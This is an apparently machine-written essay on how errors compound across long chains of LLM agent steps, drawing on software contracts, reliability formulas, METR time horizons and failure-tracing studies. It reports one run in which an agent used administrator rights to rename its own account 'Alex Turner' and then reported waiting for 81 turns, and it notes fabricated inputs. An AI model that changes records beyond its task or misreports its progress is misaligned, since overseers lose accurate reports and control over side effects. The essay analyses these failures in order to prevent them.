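# Keeping errors from compounding across long chains of agent subtasks

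## Chains of agent subtasks and contracts between steps

An AI agent works toward a goal by choosing actions, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, and reading the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary software that builds the model's input, calls the tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks.

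An agent works through a long task in *steps*, subtasks that each receive an input and pass on an output. Steps that use the outputs of earlier steps form a *chain*, and a *handoff* is the point where one step's output becomes another step's input. A single model may carry out every step, or several models with different instructions may take one each.

Language models have become very good at single steps, but finishing a long chain of them is harder. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, is named for the gap between what a model can do in one step and what the system around it can reliably finish over many. Part of this gap comes from accumulating error, because an unnoticed mistake in an early step spoils the steps that build on it. Software engineers met a version of this problem decades ago, when they began to assemble large programs from parts that different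 people had written. For every part, they wrote down what it may take for granted (its *assumption*) and what it must deliver if that assumption holds (its *guarantee*). The pair is called a *contract*.

### What the next step receives

In a typical chain, each step receives little more than the finished output of the previous one. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a chain of four agents that turns company filings into a financial analysis. Each agent receives only its predecessor's text, without source documents, a confidence score or a record of where a figure came from. Designers build chains this way partly because a model can attend to only so much text at once. The harness can fit a long task within that limit by summarizing heavily as it goes, but a summary tends to keep the conclusion and drop the evidence. There would also be little point in dividing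 the task if every step repeated the work of the steps before it.

A later step usually takes an earlier output as true. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks for chains of agents, describes how later agents may treat an earlier agent's wrong value as authoritative and build increasingly coherent work around it. In its example, an invented discount leads to an incorrect invoice.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as accepted dependence, and adds that the acceptance may be explicit, implicit or "even unthinking". It measures one component's trust in another by how little the first does to tolerate the second's failures. By that measure, a step that computes growth rates from whatever file it receives trusts the file completely, even if the model's prompt includes an instruction to be careful.

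### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service stops being correct. An *error* is an incorrect part of the system's state that may later lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error.

Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows all three. An agent in a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which has administrator rights in the company chat, renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends its question to a different colleague, and waits. For the remaining 81 turns it reports that it is still waiting, and it never copies the repository.

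The fault is the decision to rename an account instead of looking Alex up in the directory. The errors are a false name in the user database and the agent's belief that it has asked Alex. The failure comes only at the end, when there is no repository and no server. During the 81 turns in between, the agent could still have repaired the errors. Many errors never cause a failure, because something overwrites them or no later step needs them. A check at a handoff looks for errors because the fault may have left no trace for it to find, and by the time of the failure it is too late.

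### One wrong date in a sales report

For example, a company has offices in Chicago, Lyon and Madrid, and its board wants a report on third-quarter sales. An agent (1) collects the sales files from the offices, (2) converts the amounts to euros, (3) merges the files and removes duplicates, (4) computes growth rates, (5) drafts the report and (6) emails it to the board. The company's rule is to convert each quarter's sales at the exchange rate on the last day of that quarter.

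Lyon and Madrid each sold €10 million in both the second and third quarters. Chicago sold $10 million in the second and $11 million in the third. If a euro cost $1.00 on 30 June and $1.10 on 30 September, Chicago's sales came to €10 million in both quarters, and the company's total stayed at €30 million. In step 2, however, the agent converts the third-quarter sales at the 30 June rate.

| Step | With the rate of 30 September | With the rate of 30 June |
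|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect | Chicago: 11 million dollars | Chicago: 11 million dollars |
| 2. Convert | Chicago: €10 million | Chicago: €11 million |
| 3. Merge | Company total: €30 million | Company total: €31 million |
| 4. Compute growth | Company 0%, Chicago 0% | Company 3.3%, Chicago 10% |
| 5. Draft | Sales were flat | Sales grew 3.3%, led by Chicago |
| 6. Email | The board reads a correct report | The board reads a wrong report |

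Each step after step 2 does its own job correctly. Step 3 matches records by invoice number, finds every duplicate and adds up correctly. Step 4 compares 31 with 30 and gets the percentage right. Step 5 describes the percentages accurately, and step 6 sends the right file to the right people. Testing steps 3 to 6 separately, on correct inputs, would reveal no faults. The false figure is also plausible, because Chicago's sales in dollars did rise by 10%. Confirming that the files arrived undamaged would not help either because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an item in an agent's memory can be intact and still be wrong.

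In dependability terminology, one component's failure is an external fault for the component that depends on it. Step 2 failed when it delivered wrong amounts, and that failure is an external fault for step 3. The chain as a whole contains only an error until it sends the email.

The error also changes form as it moves through the chain, and each change makes it harder to detect. After step 2, a person could check the rate in the file against a published table. By step 5, the rate's date is gone, and the sentence "Sales grew 3.3%" contains nothing to look up. Singh and Pawar illustrate the same progression with a false figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold, 71.2 billion dollars instead of 63.1 billion. The second agent calculates an 8.3% increase from it. The third writes about cost headwinds and supply chain disruptions. The fourth, a reviewer that can check only whether the text is internally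 consistent, approves the analysis as well structured.

### Preconditions, postconditions and contracts

What step 3 needed from step 2 is something programmers have known how to write down exactly since the 1960s. In 1969 Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that programmers now call the Hoare triple and usually write as

{P} S {Q}

In the triple {P} S {Q}, S is a command, P is its *precondition* and Q is its *postcondition*. The triple means that if P is true before S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For instance, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is true because the command adds one to x.

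The triple covers only runs in which S finishes. Hoare's worked example is a program that divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. If the divisor is zero, the program subtracts zero forever, yet the triple remains true. Similarly, the agent that waited for Alex Turner delivered no repository at all, so it would not have violated a contract that covered only finished steps. A contract for an agent's step therefore also needs a time limit.

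Hoare's rule of composition joins two commands. If {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} are both true, then so is {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}, where the semicolon means "and then". The result of the first command is the precondition of the second. A further rule lets the first deliver more than the second needs, though never less. For the merging step, a triple might read:

{every amount is in euros at the rate of 30 September} merge {the total is the quarter's sales in euros}

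When step 2 uses the June rate, this precondition is false, so the triple guarantees nothing about the total. The triple still holds for step 3, and in that sense step 3 did its job.

Bertrand Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, used preconditions and postconditions to divide responsibility between programs. Meyer compares a program calling another for a subtask to a customer hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must provide a package weighing at most 5 kilograms and measuring no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not handle packages that don't meet these terms. An obligation for one party is usually a benefit for the other. A broken precondition is a bug in the client, the part that made the call, while a broken postcondition is a bug in the supplier, the part that did the work.

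Responsibility for the wrong date depends on the contract for step 2. If the contract specifies the quarter's closing rate, step 2 broke it. If it says only "convert all amounts to euros", step 2 kept the contract, and the person who wrote it left out a clause. Avižienis and colleagues count both cases as service failures, the first because the service departs from its specification and the second because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

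Meyer argued that each condition should be the duty of one party, never of both. Textbooks of the time advised programmers to protect every module with as many checks as possible, even redundant ones, but Meyer objected that extra checks add code, and so more places for things to go wrong. Clear responsibility matters for agents too, but Meyer treats a violation at run time as the sign of a bug, which a programmer can find and remove for good. A language model may keep its guarantee on one run and break it on the next under the same instructions, so someone has to keep checking the handoffs while the chain runs.

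Hoare could prove a triple from the text of the program, but a language model has no such text. *Lean4Agent* (2026) attaches preconditions and postconditions to the steps of agent workflows and verifies them in the proof-checking language Lean. It has to adopt as an axiom that the model does what its instruction specifies whenever the precondition holds, although an agent may not do this.

### Checking the parts separately

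Written contracts make it possible to verify a chain one part at a time, using *assume-guarantee reasoning*. The verifier first checks each part on its own, supposing that its assumption holds, and then checks that another part or the surroundings will satisfy each assumption. In the sales report, step 4 assumes a merged file without duplicates, and step 3 guarantees one. Step 1 assumes that the offices have filed their final figures, which no step in the chain can ensure, so someone at the company has to.

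Comparing what a step requires with what the previous step delivers catches mistakes that checking each step alone cannot. In one of the workflows in *Lean4Agent*, a step that composes an answer reads fields named "passages" and "summary", but the step before it produces a file with a different structure.

Stating assumptions also keeps the first half of the job manageable. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer observe that verifiers typically test a software component against every possible environment, even though it only has to work in particular ones, so their verdicts can be too pessimistic. A merging step would fail a test that required it to handle any file, but we would learn little from that failure about whether the step works for the sales report.

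Contracts can be circular, with two steps each bound to meet their guarantee only if the other does. Both can then fail without either breaking its contract. *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (Stark, 1986) therefore requires that in every run at least one guarantee in each such circle hold. A chain has a circle if, for example, step 5 can send figures back to step 4 for correction, but not if work only moves forward.

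These ideas developed over about half a century. In 1967 Robert Floyd attached assertions to flowcharts of programs. Cliff Jones (2023), in *Three Early Formal Approaches to the Verification of Concurrent Programs*, recounts that Floyd's method was applied to finished programs, whereas Hoare's rules opened the way to proving each design decision before making the next. Programs that run at the same time were harder to verify, because one can disturb what another relies on. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, dealt with processes that communicate only through messages, and specified each with two assertions, an assumption and a guarantee. As long as all earlier messages have met the assumption, the next one must meet the guarantee. In 1983 Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, addressed programs that share storage. A *rely-condition*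 states what interference a program's developer may assume, and a *guarantee-condition* limits the interference the program may cause. Jones wanted each stage of development to rest on specifications alone, so that a final test could not reveal that finished work rested on a false assumption. Meyer made preconditions and postconditions part of a programming language, Eiffel. Engineers then applied contracts beyond software. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, give a general theory and apply it to timing in cars. In aerospace research at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu worked on automating the proofs in *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*.

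For a chain of agent steps, the same ideas suggest an order of work. The designer first estimates how often the whole chain will go wrong, given how often each step does, since a chain that is already reliable enough needs no further machinery. The next task is to find the steps where errors enter and specify what those steps may assume and must deliver, including details such as the date of an exchange rate. The designer then chooses a check for each handoff and budgets for the checks, which take time and money and still miss some errors. If a single attempt at a step remains too unreliable, the designer can repeat the step and compare the results. The last task is to decide how the chain will recover when a check fails, which has to be done before the chain takes an action that can't be undone, such as step 6's email to the board.

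## Estimating how quickly reliability falls as a chain grows

Suppose each step in the sales report meets its guarantee 99% of the time when its input is correct. The board receives a correct report only if all six steps succeed, which has a probability of 0.99⁶, or about 94%. If the report is quarterly, the board receives a wrong one roughly every four years. At 95% per step, the chance of a correct report falls to 74%, and the board receives a wrong one about once a year.

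### Multiplying the success rates

If every step succeeds with probability p, and nothing corrects a mistake, then a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. We can also turn the question around and ask how long a chain can get before its chance of success drops to some level s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives the *horizon*:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and points out that when p is already high, further increases in p lengthen the horizon sharply.

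| Step success rate | Success over 6 steps | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74% | 0.6% | 14 steps | under 1 step |
| 0.99 | 94% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 99.4% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

For small error rates, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so cutting errors to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. Improving step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% does this, but the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. This is why Sinha and colleagues think short tests can make AI progress look slower than it is.

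Real steps have different success rates, which we multiply to get the success rate of the whole chain. If currency conversion succeeds 95% of the time and each of the other five steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, the sales report is correct 94.5% of the time. That is about the same as with six steps at 99%, but nearly all the failures now come from currency conversion, so improving the other steps would barely help.

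Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the chance that they all succeed, even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each rate is the chance that a step succeeds *given* that everything before it went right. People often list independence as a requirement, but the chance of two successes in a row is always the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The shortcut pⁿ also requires that the rate be the same late in the chain as early on and that no mistake ever be repaired.

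The formula became well known in debates about whether language models could reason. Yann LeCun used it in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He counted each token, a word or word fragment that the model produces, as a step. Nouha Dziri and colleagues made a related argument that year about problems with many dependent steps, such as multiplying long numbers. For tokens, the argument proved too pessimistic. If one token in a thousand were fatal, a model that reasoned for 10,000 tokens would reach a right answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Most tokens matter less than this calculation assumes, and a model can go back and correct a mistake.

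An older formula looks even worse because it measures the total loss from mistakes, not the chance of making one. It comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the program errs with probability ε per decision in the situations that the expert met, its total loss over T decisions can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The loss can grow with the square of T because a program that strays from the expert's path reaches situations it has never seen, and it may then get every remaining decision wrong. With ε = 0.001, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 decisions is about 10%. If every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, we should expect about 5 wrong decisions in 100, whereas isolated mistakes would average 0.1. The chance of any mistake matters for the sales report,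 but the number of wrong payments may matter more for an agent that pays invoices as it goes.

Quadratic growth is a bad case that better training can avoid. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell reduced the growth to linear, under suitable conditions, by having the expert also label the situations that the learner's own actions led to. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that a learner may not need these extra labels. With the logarithmic loss that developers also use to train language models, the number of examples the learner needs doesn't have to grow with the horizon, as long as the total reward stays within a fixed range and the set of possible policies isn't too complex.

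### Error rates within a single run

To test whether an agent's error rate stays constant, we need a task in which every step is equally hard. Sinha and colleagues built one by giving each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model didn't have to plan, because the researchers chose the words, and they gave it all the information it needed.

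Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families each did this task 100 times and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of still being right fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The models also made new mistakes at a higher rate as they went along. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline in this score can't come from old mistakes carried forward.

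The drop could have come from the length of the conversation or from the model reading its own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake.

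DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but these larger models also got worse as the share of errors grew.

Developers train thinking models with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue whatever came before. The harness also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh, and its reasoning didn't refer back to its old answers. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering its accuracy, although that experiment is harder to interpret because the researchers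 had to invent the flawed reasoning as well as the flawed answers.

The designer of a chain can do something similar through the harness by showing the model only its most recent turns, which made a model last much longer in the researchers' tests. This works for a running total because the next turn needs only the last total, but it would fail if a later step needed something from further back. Asking models to recheck their earlier total each turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the rechecks then filled up their context and made them fail sooner. The thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck itself.

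In another of their tests, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers alone and at adding two numbers alone. Keeping a running total of numbers the researchers supplied was harder, and doing all of it together was harder still. Someone who measured only the look-up and the addition, each separately, would have expected far longer runs than the models managed.

It is less clear how much this happens in real work. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' annotated records of agent failures on more realistic tasks for cases where an agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. They found something like self-conditioning in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These figures depend on the team's judgment about what caused each failure, and I'd trust them only as evidence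 that the pattern also occurs outside arithmetic.

Finally, the researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time when given the whole list at once. Without reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If we treat each addition as a step with a constant error rate, GPT-5's result corresponds to one fatal mistake in about 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in about 1,900. This conversion is generous to the models because they can in principle add many numbers in parallel instead of one after another.

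These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Sinha and colleagues say their results describe the models of the time and might change with further training. A designer who uses a newer model should repeat the experiment with errors planted in the history before relying on pⁿ for a long conversation.

### Success rates on tasks of different lengths

Most tasks don't divide into equal steps that we can count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach. METR has agents attempt many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for each agent that relates its success rate to task length. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

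Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether something as simple as pⁿ could explain these curves. He borrowed the idea of a *hazard rate* from the statistics of survival. It is the chance of failing in the next moment for an attempt that has not failed so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success declines like the radioactivity of an isotope, and an agent whose 50% horizon is T completes a task of length t with probability

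2^(−t/T)

This is pⁿ again, with n counting minutes of human work instead of steps. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error. His curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

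In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who had replaced the constant hazard with a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

2^(−(t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1. Ord was convinced because k came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. The values clustered around 0.6 and had barely changed over the years. Newer models had improved because their hazard was lower at every length. For the human testers, k was about 0.37.

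All three curves in the next table pass through 50% at the same point, but they differ a lot elsewhere.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success at the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

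For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard means a higher success rate than a constant hazard on tasks beyond that horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks, which are the ones people would give an agent without supervision. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. With a falling hazard (k = 0.6), it is about 1/1,160, or 17 times shorter. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the 99% horizon would be two minutes with the constant hazard and seven seconds with the falling one.

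Nobody knows which curve is right. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't publish them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

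Published horizons have grown quickly. The forum comments in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) give GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18, closer to the 0.15 predicted by k = 0.6 than to the 0.32 predicted by a constant hazard. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. METR corrected a statistical mistake in early March, and two days later *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, gave the 50% horizon as about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra, because the test had few tasks that long and the model could do nearly all of them.

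In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

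So a horizon from METR's chart is a poor substitute for measuring one's own chain. The horizons depend on how METR estimates human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change how fast they grow. The horizons also depend on the kind of work, and METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons inside the companies.

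### Rising within a run, falling across tasks

Sinha and colleagues found error rates that rise during a run, while Hamilton's analysis gives a hazard that falls. Ord says in the title that hazard rates decline "as a task goes on". But METR's data records only whether an agent completed each task, not when an attempt went wrong. The hazard comes from comparing shorter tasks with longer ones, so it can fall even if no agent becomes more reliable during a run.

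This could happen if, for example, half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. Within each group the agent has a constant hazard, but its 50% horizon is eight hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones.

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent hazard per hour since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 42% |
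| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 11% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 8% |

The apparent hazard falls from 42% to 8%, although the agent's hazard stays constant on each kind of task. Almost all the successes on longer tasks are on easy ones, so the average hazard approaches that of the easy tasks. Ord described this effect in a footnote to his first paper, months before he abandoned the constant-hazard model.

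There is good evidence that METR's tasks do vary this much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only one task in 64.

Human time may also be the wrong unit. A task that takes a person four times as long may not take an agent four times as many steps, because agents often write in one go what a person would write in several rounds. If quadrupling human time multiplied the number of steps by only 2.3, a constant error rate per step would produce k = 0.6. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks and found another distortion. Tasks that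 take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

I infer that the two findings are compatible, and that either mixed difficulty or the choice of unit could still explain the falling hazard. The hazard may also fall because agents recover from some of their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues credit much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know where each failed run first went wrong.

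An agent with an average success rate of 50% may complete half the tasks every time and the other half never. If the sales report resembles the tasks it always completes, the agent will do much better than the average suggests. A higher average won't help if the report resembles the tasks it never completes.

### Runs that derail

*The Horizon Gap* calls independent compounding a useful starting point, but concludes that the outcomes of long runs tend to be "bimodal", meaning that a run either goes fine or derails catastrophically.

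The survey bases this mainly on Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. Each subtask is very simple, yet performance often deteriorates over a long run. According to the survey, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a "meltdown" loop in some runs and rarely got out. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the model's context filling up. The results do look like two kinds of outcome, and pⁿ alone would not predict a loop. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner behaved much the same way.

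The survey's other two pieces of evidence are studies of coding agents. One found signs of strain in a run before it failed, and the other found that agents often failed after locating the right code. Both suggest that the hazard varies within a run, but neither shows whether the final results fall into two groups, so the general claim depends on evidence from a single simulated business.

It also leaves out the failures that are hardest to notice. The agents doing the financial analysis finished on schedule without derailing, but they carried a false figure for Boeing through to a well-structured final document. A harness that watches for loops and stalled runs would catch the vending machine agent's meltdown but miss the Boeing error, so I'd plan for both kinds of failure.

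### Measuring a step's error rate

Published figures transfer poorly, so designers should measure the reliability of their own steps. They first need a guarantee for each step that is precise enough for two people to agree on whether an output meets it. For step 2 of the sales report, the guarantee could be that every amount equals the office's figure converted at the quarter's closing rate, to the cent.

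The next task is to collect inputs that meet the step's assumption and whose correct outputs are known, such as sales files from past quarters that accountants have already converted. A result from a wrong input doesn't measure the step's error rate. The known outputs must also be more reliable than the step, because if 1% of the accountants' figures are wrong, they can't confirm an error rate of 0.1%.

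The test should then run the step with the same model, instructions, tools and context as in the real chain. If the step normally comes after forty others, its context should contain forty steps' outputs, including some with mistakes. Otherwise the test won't detect self-conditioning.

The number of trials needed depends on what we want to know. Suppose a step's true success rate is either 0.99 or 0.999. In 100 trials, we would expect one error in the first case and none in the second, which is far too small a difference to tell the two rates apart. The next table gives three possible tests, in which a step passes if it makes no more than the permitted number of errors.

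| Trials | Errors permitted | Chance that a 0.99 step passes | Chance that a 0.999 step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 3% |

About 630 trials are therefore enough to tell the two apart with at most a 5% risk of error either way. Showing with 95% confidence that a step succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes 2,995 trials without an error. As a rule of thumb, if n trials produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. People tend to run about twenty trials before they declare that something works, but twenty trials without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 15%.

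These numbers apply to independent trials on inputs like those the step will receive in use. Running the same 20 files through the step 30 times gives 600 results, but if the agent always succeeds on some files and always fails on others, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks, those results contain no more information than 20 would. Running many different files once each, and repeating a few to see how much the results vary, works better. The step needs to be measured again if the model, instructions or tools change.

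Complete runs of the chain also provide a direct measure of the hazard rate, which is each step's error rate among the runs that reach it intact. Each run counts only up to and including the first step that breaks its guarantee, because later steps work from bad input. If step 1 fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, 990 runs reach step 2 intact, and if step 2 fails in 33 of those, its hazard rate is 3.3%. Comparing the rates across steps shows whether errors become more common later in the chain.

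These results are worth comparing with the tests of separate steps. If the separate tests predict that 94% of reports will be right but only 85% are, some step does worse inside the chain than alone, or a contract leaves out something the next step needs. If more reports are right than predicted, the chain is probably repairing some of its errors, or some of the broken guarantees don't affect the final report.

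## Finding where errors enter and how they spread

A success rate shows how often a chain fails. To repair the chain, a designer also needs to know where the failed runs first went wrong, which the last step often doesn't show. In the sales report, the false sentence appears in step 5, but the agent chose the wrong exchange rate in step 2. Tracing a failed run means reading its log and following the wrong result back to the step where the error began.

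### From fault to failure in one run

Wang and colleagues trace each failed run between its origin and its symptom. The *origin* is the earliest fault that led to the failure. The *symptom* is the step at which the wrong output is delivered as final or the run ends. In the sales report, the origin is step 2 and the symptom is step 6, so the distance between them is four steps.

The paper's running example is the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner". The run comes from a benchmark called TheAgentCompany and used Amazon's Nova Pro model. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes.

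| Point in the run | What the agent did | What was wrong afterwards | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second browser action | Opened the user administration page | Nothing yet | |
| Seven actions later | Finished renaming its own account "Alex Turner" | The directory listed two people with that name | The directory listing |
| Next | Guessed the addresses of the repository and a wiki, then searched the web twice, all without success | Nothing new | |
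| Then | Opened a direct message to Mike Chen and began it "Hi Alex" | The agent believed it had asked Alex | The name at the top of the conversation |
| Last 81 turns | Reported that it was waiting for Alex | No repository and no server | A limit on identical turns |

A rule that stops a run after a few identical turns would save most of the 81 turns but leave a false name in the company's directory. Someone who read only the end of this log would conclude that the agent stalls, and might add that rule. Wang and colleagues suggest two further controls that act earlier. One forbids changing the directory in a task that only requires reading it, and the other checks that a message goes to the person it addresses.

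A log shows the order of events, but it doesn't prove that one caused the next. The agent might have written to Mike Chen even if it had never renamed its account. Testing this would mean restarting the run from just before the renaming, replacing that action and letting the agent continue. The test would need to be repeated several times because the agent's choices vary. Wang and colleagues therefore mark each link in a trace as observed, supported by such an intervention, or hypothesized.

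### Where errors enter

Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in this way. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a collection that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains failed attempts at real-world questions, many of which require searching the web. Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code, produced 29 of the 88 runs. The other 59 came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent had assembled for each question, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

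In the Who&When runs, the median error originated 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between an error and its symptom was 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126. As a share of the run's length, the median gap was 67%.

These percentages can make errors seem to enter earlier than they do, because an agent that has gone wrong may continue for a long time and lengthen the run. The agent that waited for Alex Turner spent 81 of its 98 actions waiting, so everything else it did falls within the first fifth of the run. Tracing each failure to its earliest fault also favors early steps, even if every step is equally risky. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so repairing the origin alone might not have prevented it.

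The origins were mostly bad choices and invented facts.

| Kind of origin | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or input | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| Coordination between agents, such as a garbled handoff | 8 | 8% |
| Tool or its interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
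| External system | 1 | 1% |

Some of the fabrications were crude. One agent passed the placeholder YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY to a tool as if it were a real key, and the tool reported success.

In 71 runs, the error began in an agent's plan, notes or beliefs. It typically passed to another agent in a message and then appeared in an action. Misread observations took the longest to surface, with a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 6 for wrong decisions and 5 for fabrications. The 8.5 figure comes from only ten runs.

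The mix of initial errors depended heavily on the system. Fabrications started 39% of the CaptainAgent failures but only 7% of the Magentic-One failures. In a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs, the error entered before the team started work, because the manager gave it a garbled or different task, so the team could fail even if it correctly answered the question it was given.

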